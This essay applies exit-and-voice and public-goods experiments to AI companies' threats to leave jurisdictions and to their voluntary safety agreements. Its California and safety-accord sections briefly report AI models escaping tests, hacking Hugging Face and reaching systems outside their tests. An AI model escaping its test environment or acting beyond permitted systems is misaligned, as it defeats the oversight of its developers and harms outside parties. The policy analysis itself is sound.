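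Mori and colleagues tested this with 191 students in Tokyo, who played every version once without learning the results until the end. The researchers used the students' choices to calculate how often a random group would succeed. When success required all five to contribute, the success rate was 30 per cent if everyone had to take part and nearly 100 per cent if people could stay out. The option to stay out raised the rate by 41 percentage points, to about 96 per cent, when four contributors were enough, and by 12 points when two were enough.

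Average earnings, including those of people who stayed out, also rose when the project needed four or five contributors. They fell slightly when it needed two, because most groups would have succeeded anyway and the people who stayed out gave up a larger reward needlessly.

Part of the improvement came from who stayed out. These students had mostly expected little of the others, and they were more likely than the rest to have kept their points when they had to take part. But some students who had kept their points in the compulsory version joined the voluntary one and contributed. They had also become more confident that the others would contribute.

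This idea is older than the flood experiments. Mori and colleagues recount that in 1993 John Orbell and Robyn Dawes had people play a two-player game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. When players could decline to play, the pairs that did play cooperated more often.

Christoph Hauert, Hannelore Brandt and others built evolutionary models in which people who stay out of a group help sustain cooperation over many rounds. The group multiplies its members' contributions and shares the result equally. If it triples them and has five members, each point contributed returns 0.6 to the person who gave it, so a member earns more by free riding. If three of the five stay out, only two people share the result and each point returns 1.5, so a member earns more by contributing.

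Cooperation repeatedly collapses and recovers in these models. When most people contribute, free riders do well and spread. Once most people free ride, staying out becomes the better choice. After enough people have stayed out, the remaining groups are small enough that contributing is worthwhile again, and the cycle starts over.

A mild punishment can stop the cycle. In the model in *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, a population of free riders who have to take part never escapes, because nobody gains by being the first to contribute. If people can stay out, everyone ends up contributing, however few did so at the start. The incentives needed for this cost only 1/*n* of what they would if participation were compulsory, where *n* is the size of the group, so a group of five would need a fifth as much.

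### Whether the people who leave still count

Mori and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the Leiden experiments to what happens to a group after someone leaves. The village dam has to surround every house, including those with private dams. If one of four villagers stops contributing, the other three must each contribute 53 points instead of 40, and if two stop, the remaining two must each contribute 80. A villager with a private dam therefore helps the common dam no more than a free rider does. In the Tokyo experiment, people who stayed out did not take up a place in a group, and the groups did not need their contributions.

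Mori and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ, between 0 and 1. If *C* people contribute, *D* join but do not contribute and *L* leave, the share of contributors that decides whether a group succeeds is

*C* / (*C* + *D* + ρ*L*).

Suppose 10 people contribute, 2 free ride and 8 leave, and a group of five needs at least four contributors to succeed. If the leavers no longer count, ρ is 0, the share of contributors is 83 per cent, and a random group succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. If they count in full, ρ is 1, the share falls to 50 per cent, and the success rate falls to 19 per cent.

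In another experiment with 182 students in Osaka, Mori and colleagues changed ρ by assigning none, half or all of the leavers to groups, where they contributed nothing. When none were assigned, 29 per cent of students left and the calculated success rate was 88 per cent. When half were assigned, 66 per cent left and success was much rarer. People who expected the leavers to burden the group were more inclined to leave too, so a moderate burden did more damage than the formula alone would suggest.

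The cases from earlier sections fall at different points on this scale, and some lie outside it. A canal costs about as much to clean after one farmer switches to a well as it did before, so ρ is close to 1. Parents who choose a private school can do better than ρ = 0 if they keep paying tax and do not vote the budget down. A fisher who empties the fishing ground before leaving does more harm than one who just stops contributing.

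All the players in Tokyo and Osaka had the same outside option, so the people who left were the pessimists. When the rich leave, a group may lose its largest contributors, and this can hurt the others even if the project shrinks to fit those who remain. In the unequal village, the two richer members pay 60 each and the two poorer ones 30. If the richer members leave and the others need a dam half as long, costing 90 instead of 180, the poorer members pay 45 each and keep 15 points instead of 30.

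## AI firms and jurisdictions since 2023: can they leave, and does the threat work?

Since 2023, some AI companies and people speaking for their industry have warned governments that strict rules would drive the companies away. The shared resource in this case is safety from AI accidents and misuse, and its upkeep consists of the testing, reporting and restraint that governments require of the companies. When richer villagers leave, the others may at least get by with a shorter dam, but a state that loses an AI company may face the same dangers as before, because a cyberattack or an engineered virus can cross its border.

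In the exit, voice and loyalty game, a company's threat to leave works only if the company would do better by leaving, which makes the threat credible, and the government depends on the company enough to give in.

### What a company escapes by leaving

People use "leaving" for several different moves, which free a company from different rules.

| Move | Rules the company can escape | Rules that still apply |
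|---|---|---|
| Relocating offices and staff | Rules for employers and laboratories, such as whistleblower protection | Rules for products, wherever the company still sells them |
| Withholding a product from a market | Rules for that product in that market | Rules for whatever else the company sells there |
| Shifting computing elsewhere | Rules for data centres, such as permits | Rules for products and for the offices that stay |
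| Changing the legal registration | Some of the law on how owners and directors run the company | Rules for products, staff and data centres |

A company that still sells in a market usually remains under that market's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that developers who market a model in the European Union must control for more risks than those who operate only in the United States. These duties apply to developers wherever they have their offices, so a European company that moved to San Francisco would still have them if it kept selling in the EU.

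Suppose a company earns 100 a year in a state whose new product rules cost it 15 a year. Moving its head office out of the state would cost 20 and save nothing as long as the company still sells there. Withdrawing the product would save 15 but lose 100. The company would lose money by carrying out either threat, so a government that knows these figures can ignore both. Delaying a new product by a month would cost only about 8, which may be worthwhile if the lawyers need the time.

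If the rules apply only to laboratories inside the state, however, moving saves 15 a year and pays for itself in 16 months. The threat to relocate should therefore carry more weight against rules on how companies develop AI than against rules on what they sell.

### Europe: a remark and some missing products

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in London that the company would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating." Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, answered the next day that the rules were not up for bargaining. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023).

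The remark was not a very credible threat. OpenAI would have given up a market of some 450 million people that rivals would gladly have served. Altman also cited technical limits on what OpenAI could do, which is closer to a warning about feasibility than to an offer to stay on better terms. The EU stood to lose a popular product but few jobs or taxes, since OpenAI had hardly any staff there.

The final Act treated models like OpenAI's more gently than some early proposals, one of which would have classed GPT-4 as "high risk". It gives the developers of the most powerful models four broadly worded duties: evaluating models, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and keeping the models secure. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. But the threat probably had little to do with this gentler treatment, because member states' governments had been reluctant to burden such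 developers from the outset, according to CSIS.

Other companies have withheld products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features from EU users that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. A month later Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Apple brought its features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, while the law was still in force.

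These moves were credible because the companies had already made them, and they cost little revenue since the companies kept selling their other products. They put pressure on the EU by making its users and businesses wait for tools that others already had. However, the disputes were mostly about competition and personal data, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety rules.

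### California: a veto, a milder law and no exodus

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. OpenAI warned that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*), but did not say in the letter that the company itself would leave. Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

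Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He may also have worried about losing companies, but we can't tell from the veto alone how much that mattered.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law also written by Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on data centre operators and auditors. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. OpenAI's rival Anthropic endorsed the law, arguing that without it companies could face growing pressure to cut back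 their safety work.

Neither company left. This shows that companies will stay under rules that largely match what they already do. It doesn't prove that the warnings about SB 1047 were false, because the law that passed was much lighter.

Later events are harder to reconcile with the warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom set up a working group on tougher rules, and in October OpenAI and Anthropic sent it proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*). Both companies wanted outside auditors working inside the leading companies and supported controls for shutting models down. Anthropic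 also wanted the state to be able to ask a court to halt a dangerous model, including its internal use and further development.

Such rules would apply inside the laboratory, so a company might escape some of them by moving, unless California also made them a condition of selling in the state. The two companies recommended this kind of rule, although it would give them more reason to leave than any other kind.

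### How much California has to lose

California depends on the industry. Insurance Journal reported in January 2026 that income tax withheld from workers' pay at companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet brings in an estimated $10 billion. That is about 3 per cent of a state budget of roughly $320 billion. "Where do you think this money comes from?" Newsom asked an interviewer. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the threat to leave "the ace up their sleeves" and said the companies played it often.

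California would still collect most of that money if it lost any single AI company. It would also keep most of it if many companies moved their head offices, because the state taxes wages for work done in California even if the employer is based in Texas. Tesla, for example, moved its head office to Texas but kept its factory in Fremont. A governor should worry more about losing the engineers, who are harder to move than a head office.

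The companies' warnings seem to influence Newsom, who in 2025 vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots. Legislators were less impressed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan planned to bring the bill back and said the lobbying wouldn't stop her colleagues. State senator Steve Padilla recalled carmakers predicting that seatbelts and airbags would ruin their industry.

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business around a new for-profit company, a condition of a $19 billion funding deal. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions asked California's attorney general to make sure the plan did not break charity law. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state as a last resort if it blocked the plan. OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed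 California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape scrutiny of its restructuring plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California according to the Wall Street Journal* points out that Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing the plan. Moving offices to another state would not have ended that review. It would also have taken time, and investors could withdraw if the plan failed.

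The dispute ended on 27 October 2025, when OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement that kept the nonprofit in control of the new company. OpenAI had already made an important concession in May, months before the report about leaving. The attorney general may have considered the risk of losing the company, but the bargain can be explained without it. Even if OpenAI stayed, he could sue and delay the funding, and OpenAI could fight him in court.

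### Colorado: a company that did move

In the clearest relocation of 2026, Palantir announced in February that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Palantir is a data-analytics company that uses AI but does not develop frontier models. Its new principal office was in a co-working space about 17 miles north of downtown Miami, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). The company did not answer questions from the Miami Herald (2026) about why it moved or how many employees would relocate.

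One possible reason for Palantir's move from Denver to Florida was a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and health care. Palantir had named the law in securities filings as a potential burden. But activists had also been protesting against the company in Denver, and Florida has stricter laws on protest. Moving would not obviously help with the AI law, as Palantir could still have to comply with it when customers in Colorado used its software.

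By May, Colorado legislators were trying to replace the law with a narrower one that would start later and give businesses time to correct violations. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) describes the pressure on them. More than 300 business leaders had complained about regulation in the state, and a chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies that had relocated or chosen another site since 2019. Governor Jared Polis replied that far more companies were arriving than leaving. Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the law, called the relocation threats "a scare tactic".

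Threats to leave look most successful in this episode, but the risk that a court might strike down the whole law would be reason enough to rewrite it. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to overturn the law, and the US Justice Department had joined the suit. Polis also broadly agreed with the White House that federal law should override state AI laws.

### Can a frontier AI firm leave the United States?

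A company can move from California to Texas without anyone's permission, but *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a frontier AI firm from leaving the country and probably would. The essay considers a company that wants to escape the US government's control altogether, which would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it.

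The US government already controls exports of advanced chips, and shipping a company's own chips to the country it is moving to counts as an export. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier firm would need to move millions, most of them in data centres that the government could easily watch.

A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest if he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. He could use it to freeze the company's funds and stop it from transferring its models. In early 2026 a court ruled against President Trump's tariffs imposed under emergency powers, but Redwood Research thinks the ruling matters little here because a freeze is an outright restriction rather than a tax.

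The staff could still leave and start again with their private savings. But they would lose the American data centres that supply most of the industry's computing, and would have trouble replacing them, because chip factories around the world rely on American equipment and software that the US government can withhold. Large foreign banks might refuse to serve them for fear of losing their own business in the United States. A company that left this way would probably fall behind its American rivals.

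The last part of the argument is about political will. Both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security, and Redwood Research compares a frontier firm leaving to the arms maker Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. It expects the government to object even if the company chose a friendly country, as the United States has pressured allies before over bank secrecy, chip exports and trade with Iran.

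One of several objections from readers was that the same government was letting Nvidia sell chips to China and American companies build data centres in the Middle East, so it might not be so strict. The essay's answer is that chip sales earn money for American companies and can be stopped later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. This is reasonable, but it supports a prediction about what politicians would do, which is less certain than the government's legal powers.

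Another objection was that export rules did not cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a company could legally send its most valuable property abroad. That objection weakened on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The concern was a possible way around the safeguards on one model's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of these powers against an AI model in this way.

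The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Lawyers doubted that export law authorized it, and it was aimed at access by foreigners, not at a company trying to move abroad. Even so, it showed that the government could act against a single company by letter, without a new law, and that the company would obey at once.

Some readers suggested a more modest move: a company could register in Europe and keep renting American data centres. This is much easier, but it leaves the US government in control of the computers. Under an order like the one in June, the company would presumably be a foreign person and need a licence to receive its own models.

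The barriers to leaving may weaken over time. Chips last only a few years, so in the long run it matters more where companies install the next ones. Engineers also leave freely in small numbers, and former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French AI company Mistral. A government's power to keep a company in can also give that company a reason to want to leave. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) writes that Austria was hoping in July 2026 to attract leading AI laboratories to the EU. Toma presents Europe's legal stability as an attraction after the trouble in Washington, but asks whether it can make up for American computing power.

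On balance, the essay seems right about a sudden departure within the next few years. If so, a company's threat to leave the country is not credible, however much the government depends on it. This doesn't help California or Colorado, which have no export controls and can't freeze assets.

### Changing the rules from Washington

Hirschman thought that owners of capital in the most powerful countries had no better place to go and so turned to voice. American AI companies have done the same, often by seeking preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. A company that moves from California to Texas still has to follow California's rules for products it sells in California, whereas preemption lifts those rules without the company having to move or stop selling there.

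A state's residents lose more when federal law overrides the state's AI rule than when a company leaves, because the rule stops applying to every company at once. This is similar to private-school parents voting on the public school budget, except that here voters in all fifty states may decide what one state can require.

Companies also have good reasons to want a single standard, as following several laws is expensive and Congress can regulate firms that a state can't. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of state ones. But the cost of following several laws is easy to exaggerate. CSIS found that the main state laws and the EU's rules all require developers to assess risks, reduce them, and publish a safety framework, though they differ on which models and dangers they cover.

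In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that paired federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, Roll Call reported. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI argued that the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

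Anthropic had argued that state rules should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

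Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft told the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted, not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape their developers' control.

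The federal draft also conflicted with Anthropic's request in California. In a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic recommended that the state be able to ask a court to halt a dangerous model. Hashim reads the federal draft as barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed this text, California could not have used the power Anthropic recommended, though a company may sensibly ask each government for the best rule that government can make.

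Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and might need reconsidering. He also argued that courts should guard against abuse of the power to block models, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power.

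The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's draft bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for, and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing the case in court. He also thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

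After June, Anthropic had good reason to fear a government that could shut off its products with a letter, and it couldn't escape that government by moving. Court review would protect it from another order like that, but would protect a reckless company just as well. The public criticism got Anthropic to promise changes within four days, faster than any threat to leave has changed a law.

AI companies disagree about regulation, which limits what their lobbying can achieve. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI objected to its wording and pointed to Illinois as a model. Meta put $20 million into a political fund focused on AI policy in California. Legislators who hear that a bill will drive the industry away can now often find a large AI company that supports it.

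## AI firms and safety agreements since 2023: refusing, leaving and loosening

Since 2023, AI companies have also made safety promises to governments and the public, often several companies at a time. No court enforces these promises. A company can refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw. It can also remain a signatory but loosen its safety practices, which is easiest when it wrote the promise itself.

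### What money can replace

Companies that cooperate on AI safety can share standards, information about what models can do, testing by outsiders, and restraint in the pace of development. A rich company can buy a private version of some of these.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes one way to test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Researchers ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how often each group succeeds. A developer with enough money can hire biologists and run this study itself, while a small one may have to rely on a shared testing body or skip the test.

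A company learns what it needs to know from in-house testing, but everyone else has to take its word for the results. Outside testing may not solve this. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

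Anthropic's reason is partly commercial, but it also has some merit as a safety argument, because details that show how fast a company is progressing may also help its rivals speed up.

| What companies can share | Private substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | The company's own safety framework | A way to compare companies, or to stop one from setting a lower standard |
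| Information about dangerous capabilities | In-house research | Warning of what rivals' models can do |
| Outside testing | In-house testing | Results that others can trust |
| Restraint in the pace of development | None | – |

The last row has no substitute because a company that slows down alone is still exposed to everyone else's mistakes. In a simple example, five companies each develop powerful models. A company with good safeguards has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that reaches everyone, and a company without them has a 2 per cent chance. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is company *i*'s chance and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

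1 − (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *r*<sub>5</sub>).

When all five companies are careful, this comes to 2.5 per cent. If one drops its safeguards, it rises to 3.9 per cent for all five, including the one that dropped them.

A company that stays outside a safety agreement still adds to the risk for those inside. It also remains exposed to that risk itself, and no amount of money will buy it private protection. By contrast, parents who choose private schools may deprive the public school of money and pressure to improve, and a farmer with a well stops helping to maintain the shared canal, but neither makes the school or the canal dangerous.

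An AI company outside a safety agreement can release models sooner or spend less on safeguards, and win customers from companies that hold back. This exit option may be worth most to a company with enough chips and engineers to use the extra time.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights from theft. Eight more companies made similar promises that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

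Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero. These scores may be too harsh, since a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. But companies have little reason to match a rival's promise if outsiders can't check whether the rival is keeping it.

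The next set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 20 companies eventually signed. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, stating which risks it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. CSIS ranks these commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and thinks the companies probably negotiated over them in the weeks before the summit. Companies may find it easy to keep promises that require little of them, as with treaties.

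At least twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. They included large firms such as Google and Microsoft, but also Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models. Following a framework under commercial pressure is harder than publishing one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, and published the first safety report on it only about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

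Some companies also let the US government test their models before release. CSIS reports that by June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing agreements to do this. An executive order that month offered companies a voluntary way to give the government early access. The White House had briefly considered something closer to a required review after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

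### Europe's code: one refusal and one partial signature

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a ready-made way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. At the end of the month, xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected the other two. Google also had reservations but signed the whole code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and much smaller developers such as Mistral.

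Meta's refusal was therefore a limited exit. Meta still had to assess and reduce serious risks, but it gave up a shared method of compliance and had to find its own, which a company with a large legal department has the resources to do. xAI accepted the only chapter about catastrophic risk, so it was a full member for the purposes of safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, which reflected the company's reasoning that if a rival had already put the world at serious risk, Anthropic would add little to the danger.

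Whether that is true depends on the danger. If a criminal can already get instructions for making a virus from one company's model, another company protects few people by withholding them, because the weakest safeguard sets the risk for everyone. But when a company loses control of its own model, the harm doesn't depend on whether a rival was careless too, so each careless developer makes an accident more likely.

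The five-company example is one of this second kind. If the four careful companies respond to a careless rival by dropping their safeguards, the total yearly risk rises from 3.9 to 9.6 per cent. If they stay more careful than the rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, but each lets its risk double to 1 per cent, the total still rises to 5.9 per cent.

Such clauses could also keep companies in an agreement, because a developer gains less by loosening its safeguards if it expects the others to follow. But following would put the remaining companies in more danger. They might still loosen their safeguards to avoid losing customers, and the clause would then spread the damage it was supposed to prevent.

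In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Its new policy did not commit it to pausing alone, and separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

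Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of the Leiden players who built private dams because they doubted the others would finish the common one. Pausing alone would have achieved little if rivals had taken the lead. But a promise to pause only matters when the company would lose something by pausing, and a company that withdraws the promise to avoid that loss gives its rivals less reason to rely on the next one.

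### The calls to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for everyone to slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, both signed.

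In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, combining exit and voice as Barry had said was possible. Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a slower pace, and the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

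The leading developers could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but they made slowing down depend on others. Huamani and Chan (2026) explain why in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*: competition had driven much of the progress, the White House did not want to lose its lead over China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been heading for very large stock market listings.

On 29 September President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that companies should establish: controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached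 systems outside their tests.

The accord contains no legal requirements and doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned to name a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility that the steps could later become law.

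On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the whole frontier. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Anthropic also adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days before using each new frontier model in this way, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic therefore held back without a binding promise to do so, but it chose when and for how long.

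Congress had not acted by early December. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay with no new laws and no real enforcement. Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders had asked for shared limits on AI capability, each of which developers could cross only after proving that their safeguards work.

### Do richer companies promise less?

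The record gives little support to a simple rule that wealth weakens commitment. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, refused to sign the European code, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are as rich or richer, signed it. Meta later joined the White House accord, which is not backed by law.

Rich companies appear on almost every list of signatories, but this is weak evidence of goodwill because governments invite the largest developers first. A start-up may be missing because nobody invited it, not because it refused. American state laws also leave out most small developers by setting thresholds for computing power, cost or revenue.

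Olson expected large members to contribute more because they have more at stake. For AI companies, this should depend on the kind of contribution. For example, a disaster might ruin two developers, one worth 1,000 and the other worth 100. A testing programme that costs 5, whoever runs it, would make the disaster one percentage point less likely. That reduction is worth 10 to the large developer and 1 to the small one, so only the large one would pay for it.

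A delay costs a larger business more, but a test does not. If a developer that delays alone loses 2 per cent of its value to rivals, the large developer loses 20 and the small one loses 2. Neither would delay alone to make the disaster one percentage point less likely. If they delay together, few customers switch, and each might lose only 0.5 per cent. The large developer then loses 5 and the small one 0.5, which is less than each gains from the lower risk.

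| Measure | Large developer gains | Large developer pays | Small developer gains | Small developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Delaying alone | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Delaying together | at least 10 | 5 | at least 1 | 0.5 |

Olson's prediction should therefore hold better for testing than for restraint, and the record fits this fairly well. Large developers run expensive tests and publish long frameworks, but they mostly want others to slow down too before they do so themselves. Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the first cleaning of the canal, which the large farmer would pay for alone. Repeated over three generations of models, the wait would put Anthropic six weeks behind a rival that didn't wait. A 75-day wait, the middle of the range proposed for the law, would put it more than seven months behind.

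Wealthy firms can also favour common rules for a self-interested reason, because the rules burden smaller competitors more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would turn regulation to the industry's advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big developers can absorb fixed costs that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. In the example, a law requiring both developers to spend 5 on tests would cost the small one 5 per cent of its value and the large one 0.5 per cent.

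Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them. A law could still shift some of the cost, for instance by having the state pay for testing small developers' riskiest models.

A company's position in the race may matter as much as its wealth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that holds every company where it is suits the leader better than a company trying to catch up. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry should police itself.

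Amodei thinks a company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its good practices, and that this works best for the company in front. But he acknowledges that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. The contribution Olson would expect from the largest member may therefore also make the danger arrive sooner.

### Does one refusal lead to another?

There is no good evidence that one company's refusal has made another refuse or loosen its promises. After Meta rejected the European code, Anthropic and Google said they would sign it, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Anthropic's February decision comes closest, since it rested on what rivals might do, but Anthropic was responding to competition in general, not to a particular company leaving an agreement.

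The harm could occur without leaving public evidence. A company that expects other companies to show less restraint may never propose the stricter promise it would otherwise have made. Only its internal records could show this, and companies rarely publish them.

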